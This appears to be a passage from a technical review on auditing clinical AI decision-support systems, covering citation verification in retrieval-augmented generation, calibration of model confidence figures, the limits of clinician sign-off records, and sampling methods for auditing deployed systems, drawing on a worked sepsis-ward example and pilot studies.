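Rewriting older logic in this form can introduce errors, and the paper seems to contain one. It prints a branching set of rules and then a supposedly equivalent list. Unless one of two further conditions holds, the branching version excludes a variant that probably disables a gene. In the list, a later rule can still include that variant because of a separate damage score. Such variants rarely have that score, so the difference may never matter. But the validator wouldn't catch it, because it checks the kind of evidence and not the logic.

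### What rules cost

Bouzinier and colleagues describe a workflow in which a specialist states each rule in ordinary language, a programmer encodes it, and the two add the labels together. They then validate the rule and test it on known cases. When medical knowledge changes, somebody has to revise the rule and validate it again.

Rules also cover only what people have encoded. Das and colleagues' engine has seven entries for dengue, malaria and influenza, each linking a missing finding to a confirmatory test. A patient with typhoid would get traces for those three diseases and none for typhoid. Even a simple recommendation can need more facts than it seems to. Das and colleagues note that one dengue test is useful during the first seven days of illness and a different one is the main test afterwards, so a rule for choosing between them needs the date symptoms began.

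A nurse's note that the patient seems confused would not trigger any of the four ward rules. It might affect a language model's advice, which is one reason hospitals want to use models. A reasonable compromise is to write rules for a few dangerous situations, use the model for the rest, and record whether a rule or the model produced each part of the advice.

Hospitals may also find it hard to add traces to their existing software. Curcin describes TRANSFoRm, a European project that built provenance recording into tools for primary care, including one that helped doctors with diagnosis. Replacing established medical software is expensive and disruptive, and its owners see little reason to do so while the benefit is unclear. Clinical experts also have to help define what the records mean.

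### Four checks on a citation

Das and colleagues' engine links its medical knowledge to source files, but the validator checks only that each file exists, not what it contains. The same gap affects retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the prompt, and the model cites them in its answer.

Suppose the ward system writes "Repeat the lactate after four hours, and give fluids if it is still raised", with a link to the hospital's sepsis guideline. An auditor can ask four separate questions about that link:

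| Question | How to answer it | Can software do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Look up its identifier in a catalogue | Yes, if the catalogue covers it |
| Did the system retrieve it? | Compare the citation with the stored list of retrieved passages | Yes |
| Does it support the sentence? | Compare the sentence with the passage | In part: software can match a quotation exactly, but a person or a second model has to judge the meaning |
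| Did it influence the answer? | Remove or change the passage and run the model again | Yes, but only by experiment |

### Existence and retrieval

Models with search tools now seldom invent medical sources. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) checked 4,863 citations that three models produced while answering open research questions, and only about 0.7% had no matching record. An earlier pass overcounted invented citations more than tenfold because it treated temporary refusals from the catalogue's server as missing records. Web pages are harder to check. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a general audit of search-based models, could retrieve only 58.3% of the web addresses the models cited.

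Citations to books and local documents can also be hard to verify. *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination* tested models on a dental specialty exam. In one set-up, the researchers could fully verify about 62% of GPT-5's citations to journal articles but only 36% of those to books. A hospital's own sepsis guideline won't be in a public catalogue, so the hospital needs its own list of documents and versions. Alu and Oluwadare (2026), in *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support*, suggest logging every change to the document collection. An auditor could then tell which version of the guideline was in force on the day of the advice.

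Some ways of citing a source make it easy to check whether the system retrieved it, and others make it slow. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had medical experts match 1,627 references to retrieved passages by comparing titles, web addresses and context. If each passage has an identifier and the schema allows the model to cite only those identifiers, a program can do the matching instantly.

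The experts judged only 22% of the retrieved passages relevant. GPT-4o cited about half of the relevant ones, and most of the passages it cited were irrelevant. Its answers were also slightly less factual with retrieval than without. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one might select passages better, but it can't cite a relevant passage that the search failed to find.

### Support for the sentence

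Jeong also checked whether the real sources supported their claims. One model gave a roughly correct figure for the effectiveness of a COVID-19 vaccine but cited an eye study that never mentioned vaccines. With one language model as judge, 15.9% of citations didn't support their claims at all; with a second, the figure was 10.6%. Both judgments used only titles and abstracts, although a smaller test with full texts gave a similar result. The people who checked a sample were not medical experts and flagged fewer citations than the models did, so the true rate is uncertain.

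Studies report much higher failure rates when they count whole answers rather than individual statements. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), Wu and colleagues' 2025 audit SourceCheckup found that 50–90% of answers from seven models were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. These figures are compatible, since if each statement independently has a 70% chance of support, an answer with five statements has only a 17% chance of full support.

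Consumer search has the same problem. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and examined the AI summaries above the search results. After correcting for errors by their checking software, they estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements that had citations. One summary included advice to a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of its cited pages contained that advice. Factual claims with no citation made up 20.8% of all statements, and an audit that checks only citations would miss them.

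Exact quotations make it easier to check whether a source supports a claim. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models passages from heart and diabetes guidelines and asked them to attach a quotation to every claim. Software checked that each quotation appeared in the source, and a language model judged whether it supported the whole claim. The table shows results for four of the models as percentages of all their claims.

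| Model | Quotation found in the source | Quotation fully supports the claim | Full support after a search for better quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |

Claude Opus 5 scores 98% on the automatic check, but only 37.1% of its claims have full support. Most of the rest have partial support. On the ward, a quotation such as "repeat lactate after four hours if above 2 mmol/L" would support the first half of the system's sentence but not the advice about fluids. The last column shows that the passages often contained the missing support, but the model quoted too little. A failed support check therefore doesn't mean the claim is false.

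These results are hard to reconcile with an expectation behind Alu and Oluwadare's design, which has not been implemented. They expect a known source to support every assertion "by construction" because the model may reason only from retrieved documents. Zhang and colleagues gave their models the right kind of documents and explicit instructions, yet more than a fifth of the best model's claims lacked full support.

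A source can also support a sentence and still be wrong for the patient. *When fluency outpaces provenance* treats whether a source suits the patient as a separate question, which depends on things like the study's population and date. For example, a guideline for children might support the ward system's sentence word for word but be the wrong source for a 71-year-old patient.

### Influence on the answer

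A model can write an answer from what it learned in training and then attach a document that happens to agree. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalisation and report finding it in up to 57% of citations in their experiments. They count a citation as faithful only if the system retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and causally influenced it.

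van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, as it answered simple factual questions. The decision to add a citation seemed to depend heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the question and the document. When they amplified the parts of the model involved, it added more than 90% of the citations it had previously missed, while its answers barely changed. So a citation can appear without the document having shaped the answer. Nobody can assume that larger models work the same way on medical questions.

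An auditor can measure a document's influence by removing it, much as in the tests of stated reasons. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) defines the effect on a claim as:

$$\text{influence} = P(\text{claim} \mid \text{document present}) - P(\text{claim} \mid \text{document removed})$$

Suppose the ward system recommends a repeat lactate in 19 of 20 runs with the guideline and in 18 of 20 without it. The influence is 0.95 − 0.90, or 0.05, which could easily be due to chance. The model probably recommends a repeat lactate with or without the guideline.

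Changing a document can reveal influence that removing it misses. *RAG-Stress* (2026) changes a single assertion in a retrieved passage and keeps everything else the same. If the auditor changes "four hours" to "eight hours" in the guideline and the model then writes "eight hours" in 17 of 20 runs, the interval came from the guideline, even if the advice to repeat the test came from elsewhere.

The report should store the four results separately, because a single field called "verified" would hide which checks somebody had made:

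```
"citation": {
  "sentence": "Repeat the lactate after four hours, and give fluids if it is still raised.", // model
  "source_id": "sepsis-guideline-v7-p12",       // model
  "source_exists": true,                        // system
  "was_retrieved": true,                        // system
  "quotation_found": true,                      // system
  "support": "partial",                         // model (second model as judge)
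  "influence": "not_tested"                     // system
}
```

A language model wrote the "support" entry, so the hospital should record which model it was and have clinicians check a sample of its verdicts.

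## Checking confidence figures and clinician sign-off

An auditor can check a citation in the ward patient's report by reading its source. The model's stated confidence of 0.9 and the doctor's "accepted" have no such source. To find out how reliable confidence figures and sign-offs are, the auditor has to compare many reports with what later happened to the patients.

### What 90% confidence should mean

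A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right. Suppose 200 of the ward system's reports state 90% confidence, and 144 of those ratings turn out to be right. The accuracy is 72%, so the model is overconfident by 18 percentage points. An auditor can't detect this from one report, because even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong one time in ten when it states 90%, and the ward patient's rating could be one of the wrong ones.

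Researchers usually group answers by stated confidence, find the gap in each group, and average the gaps according to the size of the groups:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

Here *n* is the number of answers in group *b* and *N* is the total. If another 100 reports state 60% confidence and 66 are right, the error is (200/300 × 0.18) + (100/300 × 0.06), or 0.14. The formula uses absolute differences, so 0.14 doesn't show that the model was overconfident in one group and underconfident in the other.

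A confidence figure can be calibrated and still not help a doctor choose which reports to check. For example, a model that is right 72% of the time has a calibration error of zero if it writes "72%" on every report. Researchers therefore also measure how well the figures rank right answers above wrong ones, usually with a score called AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

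### Three figures called "confidence"

| Figure | Where it comes from | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model writes a number, as it writes any other text | Nothing extra |
| Token probability | Software reads the probability the model gave to its chosen answer | A supplier that makes these probabilities available |
| Agreement | Software repeats the call and counts how often the answer is the same | Several calls for each patient |

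The model states the first field itself, while the system records the other two. Those two are therefore measurements of the model, but they can still be badly calibrated.

Software can read a token probability at the point in the JSON where the answer goes. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) does this for the diagnosis field, recording the highest probability and its lead over the second-highest. For the ward patient, the software might find 55% for "low" and 40% for "moderate", and a doctor would learn much more from those figures than from "low" alone.

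Constrained decoding can distort this number because it raises the probabilities of the permitted answers, so the report should say whether the software read the probabilities before or after blocking the other answers. The model's own reasoning can also distort it. If the model has already written "this patient is low risk", the probability of "low" in the risk field will be close to 100%, however doubtful the reasoning was.

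*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared stated confidence with token probability for nine models on 2,522 US licensing-exam questions. Stated confidence was nearly always above 80%, in multiples of five. Token probability was better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones for every model. For Llama 3.1-70b, its ranking score was 0.84, against 0.58 for stated confidence. The models date from 2024, and the study excluded Claude and Gemini because their suppliers didn't provide token probabilities at the time.

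Agreement between repeated runs can be measured for any model, but each case has to be run several times. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 94 multiple-choice cases, running each case 20 times per model. It also tested a combined score, which multiplies an answer's share of the runs by its average stated confidence. The table shows the ranking scores.

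| Model | First stated confidence | Agreement over 20 runs | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

With only 94 cases, most of the differences within a row could be due to chance. The exception is Gemini, whose stated confidence was almost useless but whose agreement was fairly good. A hospital therefore can't tell which kind of confidence figure is best without testing its own model.

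### How well calibrated are medical models?

In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked six models 2,000 medical exam questions, then asked each to rate its confidence in its answers from 0 to 100. Calibration error ranged from 0.06 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.127 for GPT-4o. Accuracy did not reliably predict calibration, as Gemini 2.5 ranked second for accuracy but fifth for calibration.

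The average error also varied by specialty, from 0.041 for skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. The skin figure may be near the lowest this test could produce. With 100 questions per specialty, a perfectly calibrated model that was right 90% of the time would show an error of about 0.024 by chance, and more if its answers were spread over several confidence levels. Boie and colleagues are wrong to say that an error of 0.10 means at least one confidently wrong recommendation in ten, because a model that states 60% confidence and is right 70% of the time has the same error.

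Results from other tasks are often worse. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, Grok rated its certainty 10 out of 10 in 69.2% of cases, and the best correlation between any model's certainty and its accuracy was only 0.124. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) used a model to work out the sequence of patients' treatments, and found a calibration error of 0.278. The model's figures overstated how many errors remained, which is safer than understating them but wastes clinicians' time. Reviewers relying on those figures to get the error rate below 5% would have checked 84% of the patients, when about 63% was enough.

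A model can do well on average and still be dangerously overconfident about one group of patients. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a model was mostly right and rather underconfident overall. But when features of Alzheimer's disease and depression conflicted, it was right in four of nine trials, with an average confidence of 72.8%. Nine trials are too few to estimate the model's accuracy in such cases, but the result is a good reason to examine difficult cases separately.

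For the ward patient, the most important check is whether confidence falls when information is missing or old. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, replaced the right option in 500 exam questions with "insufficient information" and report that some of their five models kept choosing wrong options with high confidence. In a second test, they added warnings that details might be incomplete, and accuracy barely changed. They also count unchanged confidence in this test as a failure, but the warnings removed nothing from the questions, so a model had little reason to become less sure. Neither test took away a clinical finding. The hospital could test the effect of old information itself by dating the lactate sample a day earlier and checking whether the stated confidence drops.

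### What recalibration can repair

If the ward system is right only 72% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, software can replace the 90% with 72%. This is called recalibration, and it requires past cases with known right answers. It works well when a system ranks patients correctly but gives the wrong probabilities. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) describes a risk score for appendicitis in children that separated high-risk from low-risk patients well but gave misleading probabilities, which a simple formula corrected. The study fitted and tested the formula on the same patients, so it reports the improvement only as "apparent". A hospital should test its own formula on cases that it did not use to fit it.

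Recalibration can't add information to a confidence figure. Shen (2026) proves in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* that any adjustment that keeps the figures in the same order leaves their ranking score unchanged. For example, if every "90%" becomes "72%" and the order is kept, the same reports stay at the top of the list.

In *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction*, Sinhal, Sinhal and colleagues (2026) asked MedGemma, a medical version of Google's Gemma 3, to name the tissue in 10,004 images of bowel samples. It was right 40.6% of the time but stated 95% confidence for 96% of the images, and its ranking score was 0.499. Recalibration cut the calibration error from 0.553 to 0.010, but it did so by giving nearly every image a confidence of about 41%, so a pathologist still couldn't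 tell which answers to check.

Gemma 3, without the medical training, had a ranking score of 0.70 on the same images, and recalibration did improve its figures. MedGemma's stated confidence became more informative under one differently structured prompt, so a hospital that changes a prompt should test the confidence figure again, even if accuracy stays the same.

These results affect any rule that lets confident answers through. ClinGuard has adjustable thresholds for the actions it checks, and Wu and colleagues give a confidence cutoff of 0.9 as an example starting value. With MedGemma's original confidence figures, nearly every answer would pass that cutoff, even though 59% were wrong.

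A hospital needs more cases than it might expect to choose a cutoff safely. Suppose 100 past reports are above the cutoff and five are wrong. The observed error rate is 5%, but the upper 95% confidence limit is about 10%. Shen applied this kind of limit to 11 small models on two sets of general questions, using 200 questions to set each cutoff. Shen could guarantee an error rate below 20% for only three of the 22 pairs of model and question set, and could not guarantee 10% for any of them.

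Even that guarantee holds only if future patients resemble past ones. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites evidence that calibration gets worse when they don't. The report should therefore keep the original figure beside the recalibrated one, along with the version of the formula and the dates of the cases it was based on.

### What a sign-off proves

The "accepted" entry in the ward report records a click from the account dr-0312 at 14:05:31. It does not show whether the doctor examined the evidence or would have decided differently without the advice. Other fields that people fill in have similar limits.

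| Entry | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Reviewed" | Somebody marked the advice as reviewed | What they looked at |
| "Accepted" | Somebody chose to accept it | Whether they agreed with it, followed it or just closed the window |
| "Overridden" | Somebody chose to reject it | Whether they were right, and what they did instead |
| Override reason | Somebody chose or typed this reason | Whether it was the real one |

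A log can also show that a clinician had access to a model without showing whether they used its advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases, some with a language model and some without. Those with the model scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it. Presumably the doctors who had the model often disregarded its better answers or failed to draw them out.

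A clinician's sign-off is stronger evidence that the advice was right when clinicians catch more of the system's mistakes. Suppose the ward system rates 1,000 patients and is wrong about 100. If doctors accept 95% of the right ratings and 80% of the wrong ones, they accept 855 right ratings and 80 wrong ones. About 8.6% of the accepted ratings are then wrong, only slightly below the 10% error rate before review. If doctors accept only 10% of the wrong ratings, the figure falls to 1.2%. The ratings are marked "accepted" in both cases, so an auditor can't tell from that word alone how often doctors catch mistakes.

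### How often people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

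The experiment compared each reader with themselves, which makes the effect convincing. But the AI was simulated, and nearly a third of its later suggestions were wrong. On a ward where the AI makes fewer errors, doctors might trust its advice more and check it less.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a similar pattern in a simulation with 223 health professionals. Wrong advice pushed their accuracy below what they achieved unaided, while right advice made a correct decision ten times as likely. (That probably refers to the odds, since a tenfold rise in probability is possible only if fewer than one unaided decision in ten was right.)

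The same review concludes that explanations don't consistently help clinicians notice errors and sometimes increase their trust in wrong advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from a model helped less experienced doctors. Biased output greatly reduced that benefit, and additional chain of thought did not restore it, as we would expect if the explanation supports the same wrong answer. A doctor who reads that "recent lactate is only mildly raised" has one more reason to accept "low risk". Stating when the sample was taken would probably help more, because that fact counts against the advice.

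Sign-off fields also miss errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes these from errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice. If the ward system raises no alarm about a deteriorating patient, there may be nothing to accept or override, and so no sign-off for an auditor to examine.

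### Overrides and their reasons

Dinc and Ardic, in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, suggest monitoring how often clinicians override a system. Under ClinGuard, when overrides exceed a set rate, the hospital also tries a new threshold in the background and adopts it only after clinicians have reviewed the results. The review is essential because the override rate alone doesn't show whether clinicians overrode the right ratings. Suppose two wards each receive 100 ratings, 10 of them wrong, and each overrides 10. One ward may have caught all 10 errors, while the other caught one and rejected nine correct ratings.

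Recorded reasons help only if they are true, and hospitals can check some of them against the chart. Drug alerts are a good place to start because their reasons often refer to something that leaves a record.

| Reason for overriding a drug alert | What to look for in the chart |
|---|---|
| "Patient has taken this drug before without problems" | An earlier prescription, and no reaction recorded after it |
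| "Will monitor blood tests" | A relevant test within the next few days |
| "Dose already adjusted" | A changed dose before the alert |
| "Benefit outweighs risk" | Nothing specific |

Suppose doctors give "will monitor blood tests" as the reason for 200 overrides, and only 120 of the patients have a test within three days. The other 80 cases need a closer look, but the stated reason wasn't necessarily false. Some patients may have gone home or stopped the drug, and a doctor may have meant to order the test and forgotten. The 120 tests may not have resulted from the overrides either, since many hospital patients have daily blood tests anyway. A fair comparison would include similar patients whose doctors gave a different reason.

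### Better records and what they cost

The hospital can learn more if the doctor records a judgement before the advice appears. An extended entry for the ward patient might look like this:

```
"review": {
  "judgement_before_advice": "moderate",       // human
  "judged_at": "2026-03-12T14:02:40Z",         // system
  "advice_shown_at": "2026-03-12T14:03:01Z",   // system
  "lactate_result_opened_at": null,            // system
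  "response": "accepted",                      // human
  "responded_at": "2026-03-12T14:05:31Z"       // system
}
```

The auditor can see that the doctor first thought "moderate" and then accepted "low". Across many patients, the hospital can count how often advice changed a right judgement to a wrong one, and the reverse.

*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* used this design with 42 doctors, who diagnosed 40 cases and then, on the same day, diagnosed them again with a model's output. The second attempt was also a second look at the case, so some doctors may have changed their minds without the model's help. The ward record has the same problem, and it also takes up doctors' time. If each judgement takes 20 seconds, 1,000 assessments a day would take more than five and a half hours, and a random sample of one in 20 would take about 17 minutes.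 Emergencies should be exempt, because nobody should have to fill in a box before seeing an urgent warning.

Logging what the doctor opened needs no extra typing, and the hospital's access log may already contain much of this information. In the example, the doctor had the advice on screen for two and a half minutes and didn't open the lactate result. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the doctor didn't check the result's age, since a nurse might have mentioned it or the doctor might have seen it that morning. A long viewing time is even weaker evidence that the doctor read the advice carefully, because the doctor might have left it on screen and walked away.

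A more direct test is to show clinicians cases where the AI's advice is known to be wrong and count how many errors they catch. The hospital should use old or invented cases in a separate training system, since wrong advice planted in a real patient's chart could harm the patient. The set also needs plenty of correct advice, or a doctor who rejects everything will get a perfect score. Clinicians may be more alert when they know they are being tested, so the results probably overstate how many errors they catch in routine work.

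Staff have good reason to object to the extra questions and the logs. The questions take time from patients, and the logs record how fast each person works and what they look at. After an incident, a hospital could use a four-second viewing time to blame a doctor for what was mainly a software fault. Doctors who know that managers watch these figures can leave a results page open or wait before clicking, which makes the log less accurate and the job more unpleasant.

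Ten planted errors per doctor are too few to rank individuals. A doctor who catches eight of ten could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. If a whole department catches 160 of 200, the range is roughly 74% to 85%, which is narrow enough to show whether a new screen design helps. The hospital could therefore agree with staff beforehand to report results only for groups. It could also agree to collect first judgements from a small random sample, to release one person's viewing record only for a specific investigation, and to log who asked for it.

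## Auditing a deployed system with its reports

A hospital can use decision reports in two kinds of audit. After a patient comes to harm, an auditor reads that patient's reports to find out what part the AI system played. An auditor can also compare thousands of reports with the patients' outcomes to see how well the system works in general.

### One harmful case

Suppose the ward patient collapses at 23:00, nine hours after the system called the risk "low", and goes to intensive care. An auditor could investigate in five steps:

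1. Confirm that the record is complete. Check the hash chain against the outside witness, and look for every message that a call should produce. If the system runs every hour, there should be other reports on this patient from before and after 14:02.
2. Rebuild the inputs. Follow each pointer to the version of the data that the software read, then list anything in the chart at 14:02 that the software left out.
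3. Recalculate. Apply the hospital's fixed rules to the stored values. A six-hour limit on lactate results, for example, would have excluded this one.
4. Re-run. Give the same version of the model the same input about 20 times, then change or remove the lactate and repeat.
5. Compare with the chart. Find out what the doctor did after reading the advice, and how the patient's condition changed.

Before re-running the model, the auditor has to rebuild the original inputs without any results that arrived later, because a re-run on the wrong inputs tests a different case. Suppose the laboratory released a new lactate of 4.1 at 14:20. It now appears in the chart close to the "low" rating, but the doctor accepted the advice at 14:05 and couldn't have seen it. The auditor should look for the 15:00 report, because the system should have had the new result by then.

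Hindsight can distort the last step too. Clinicians who know that a patient collapsed will probably judge the earlier advice more harshly, so the auditor should first show them only the rebuilt inputs and ask for their own rating. The auditor should then ask whether better advice would have changed the patient's care. If the doctor ordered antibiotics and a new blood sample at 14:10 anyway, the "low" rating may have done no harm.

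*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes two deaths that show how much can depend on a field recording whether the clinician saw an alert. The paper studies AI Consult, a language-model tool that checks clinicians' notes for errors at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. One of the patients who died was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. AI Consult produced several red alerts, its most serious kind, advising the clinician to reassess the child's breathing and give oxygen. Reviewers couldn't tell whether the clinician had seen the alerts, because at that time they didn't reliably appear on the screen and Penda wasn't yet tracking whether clinicians acknowledged them.

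The other patient was a young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse. The log again contained red alerts, but this clinician was in a comparison group, so the software recorded the alerts without displaying them. Without a log field for what appeared on the screen, an auditor might have concluded that the clinician ignored a warning.

### The whole deployment

An audit of a whole deployment also has five steps:

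1. Reconcile the number of reports with the number of patients who should have one.
2. Draw a sample of reports, with separate samples for small groups.
3. Have clinicians judge the sample against a standard that doesn't come from the system itself.
4. Split the results by patient group, time of day and place.
5. Act on the results, then check whether the change worked.

The system produces no report for a patient it never scored, so the auditor first compares the number of patients with reports to the number who stayed on the ward. Suppose 1,000 patients stayed on the ward last month and 930 have at least one report. The other 70 might include some of the sickest, such as patients who went to intensive care before the system's first scheduled run. The auditor needs the hospital's own list of admissions to find them. The auditor can also take a list of everyone who went to intensive care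 and look for their reports.

The gap can be much larger than 70 in 1,000. In the first version of AI Consult, clinicians had to press a button to get advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians used it in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations over three months in 2024. In the first month, use ranged from 29.3% of consultations at one clinic to 53.7% at another. Clinicians may have asked for advice mainly on hard cases, or mainly when they had time, so an auditor can't assume that the other 41,696 consultations were similar.

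### How many reports to read

If a proportion *p* of reports contain an error, the chance that a random sample of *n* reports contains none is:

$$P(\text{no errors in the sample}) = (1 - p)^n$$

If the error rate is 2%, a sample of 150 will contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.98 to the power of 150 is 0.048). A sample of 150 with no errors is therefore good evidence that the error rate is below about 2%, but not that it is zero. Detecting rarer errors reliably requires much larger samples.

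| True error rate | Reports needed for a 95% chance of including at least one error |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The formula works only if the reports are independent. In Bern, Noori and colleagues had 223,840 records from 212 patients, because the early-warning model BEACON made a new prediction every five minutes. Two predictions made five minutes apart for the same patient concern almost the same case, so an auditor would learn much less from 150 records of ten patients than from 150 records of 150 patients. Noori and colleagues therefore calculated their margins of error by resampling whole patients.

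A random sample can also miss a small group entirely. The New York pilot, which logged predictions of missed appointments, had 2,122 evening records among 2,914,264. A random sample of 1,000 would contain 0.73 of them on average, and nearly half of such samples would contain none. If the auditor drew 100 records from the evening group alone, the margin of error on the no-show rate would be about 10 percentage points, small enough to reveal the 27-point gap between the predicted and actual rates. Software can check attendance for all 2,122 records without sampling, but sampling is unavoidable when a clinician has to read each report.

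An auditor who combines separate samples needs to weight each one by its group's share of all reports. Suppose clinicians read 150 evening reports and 150 others, and find errors in 20% of the first group and 2% of the second. The simple average is 11%, but evening reports make up only 0.07% of the total, so the overall error rate is still about 2%.

### What the MedLog records revealed

Each of these findings from the MedLog pilots needed information besides the model's output.

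| Pilot | Finding | What it needed besides the model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Bern | Among patients who deteriorated within eight hours, average predicted risk fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as lactate results aged | Sampling times, and which patients later deteriorated |
| Bern | 16.5% of alarms came in the first hour after admission | Admission times |
| New York | Patients missed 58.5% of evening appointments, against a predicted 31.7% | Appointment times and attendance |
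| New York | Missed appointments rose by about 5.5 percentage points in severe weather, and the model ranked patients less well | The US National Weather Service's archive |
| Ho Chi Minh City | Alerts stayed frequent while patients recovered from tetanus | Clinicians' grades of severity over time |

In Bern, the later outcomes made the lactate finding convincing. Doctors test patients less often as they improve, so lower scores with older results could have been correct, but not for patients whose circulation was about to fail. However, BEACON's definition of circulatory failure requires a lactate above 2 mmol/L, so a patient whose circulation failed while nobody measured lactate might not be counted. The missing patients would be those with the oldest results.

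Noori and colleagues found similar alarm rates in the first hour for patients who later deteriorated and those who stayed stable (16.4% and 17.4%). These early alarms did little to distinguish the two groups, which supports the unit's decision to stop sending them to physicians. A hospital that makes such a change should keep recording the alarms it withholds, so that an auditor can count any patients an early alarm might have helped.

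The New York result shows why an auditor should look for other differences before blaming the time of day. Women's health accounted for 42.2% of evening appointments but only 5.9% of the rest. If the model also underestimates missed appointments in women's health during the day, a correction for evenings would target the wrong cause. The auditor should also check how clinics record attendance, because staff who leave without checking in the last few patients could produce the same pattern.

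A likely explanation for the finding from Ho Chi Minh City is that the model was trained on few recoveries, because over 70% of the patients in the tetanus training data came from studies that recorded them only between about the first and fifth days in hospital. But the pilot had only 15 patients, and the analysis of their alerts covered the first 100 hours after they enrolled, whereas recovery from tetanus can take weeks. The log contains only alerts, so an auditor would also need to know how long each patient was monitored to tell whether a high count reflects frequent alerts or longer monitoring.

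The more ways an auditor splits the records, the more differences will appear by chance. BEACON ranked patients by their risk of circulatory failure less accurately for women (AUROC 0.81) than for men (0.87). Noori and colleagues tracked this gap in 18-day periods. In early February 2026 it reached 0.31 and briefly set off their statistical warning, then shrank. They think the spike came from the small number of patients in each period. The pilot included only 64 women.

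The opposite mistake is to treat a difference that could be due to chance as proof of fairness. Both models in the simulation by Alu and colleagues were trained on data with a planted gender bias, but only one showed a statistically significant gap. The share of true cases the other model caught differed by 5.5 percentage points between the sexes, which a test on 1,000 patients couldn't distinguish from chance. A gap of that size might still matter in a hospital with 100,000 patients.

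### When the advice changes the outcome

A system can look less accurate than it is when doctors act on its ratings and prevent the outcomes it predicted. Suppose the ward system rates 100 patients "high", and 40 of them would deteriorate without extra treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 20 of the deteriorations. The reports then show only 20 deteriorations among 100 high ratings, so the system seems half as accurate as it was. The Ho Chi Minh City pilot largely avoided this problem because the alerts went to a study clinician who wasn't treating the patients, and the staff treating them didn't know about the alerts.

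It is just as hard to tell from the reports whether advice changed what doctors did. In Bern, Noori and colleagues found that staff measured lactate within four hours after 74% of alarms, compared with 60% of randomly chosen times without an alarm. After adjusting for the time since the last test, they estimated that the rate of testing was 1.84 times as high after an alarm (95% confidence interval 1.29 to 2.62).

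The alarms may have prompted the extra tests, but a patient's deterioration could also have led to both, since a doctor who notices that a patient looks worse will order a test with or without an alarm. Noori and colleagues therefore don't claim that the alarms caused the extra tests. If they did, there may also be a feedback loop. BEACON gives higher scores to patients with recent results, so a test ordered because of one alarm could help trigger the next.

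To separate these explanations, a hospital can run the system but hide its advice from some clinicians. The auditor then compares what happens after a visible alarm with what happens after a hidden one. The Bern records come from the part of a randomised trial in which staff received alerts, so they include no hidden alarms.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

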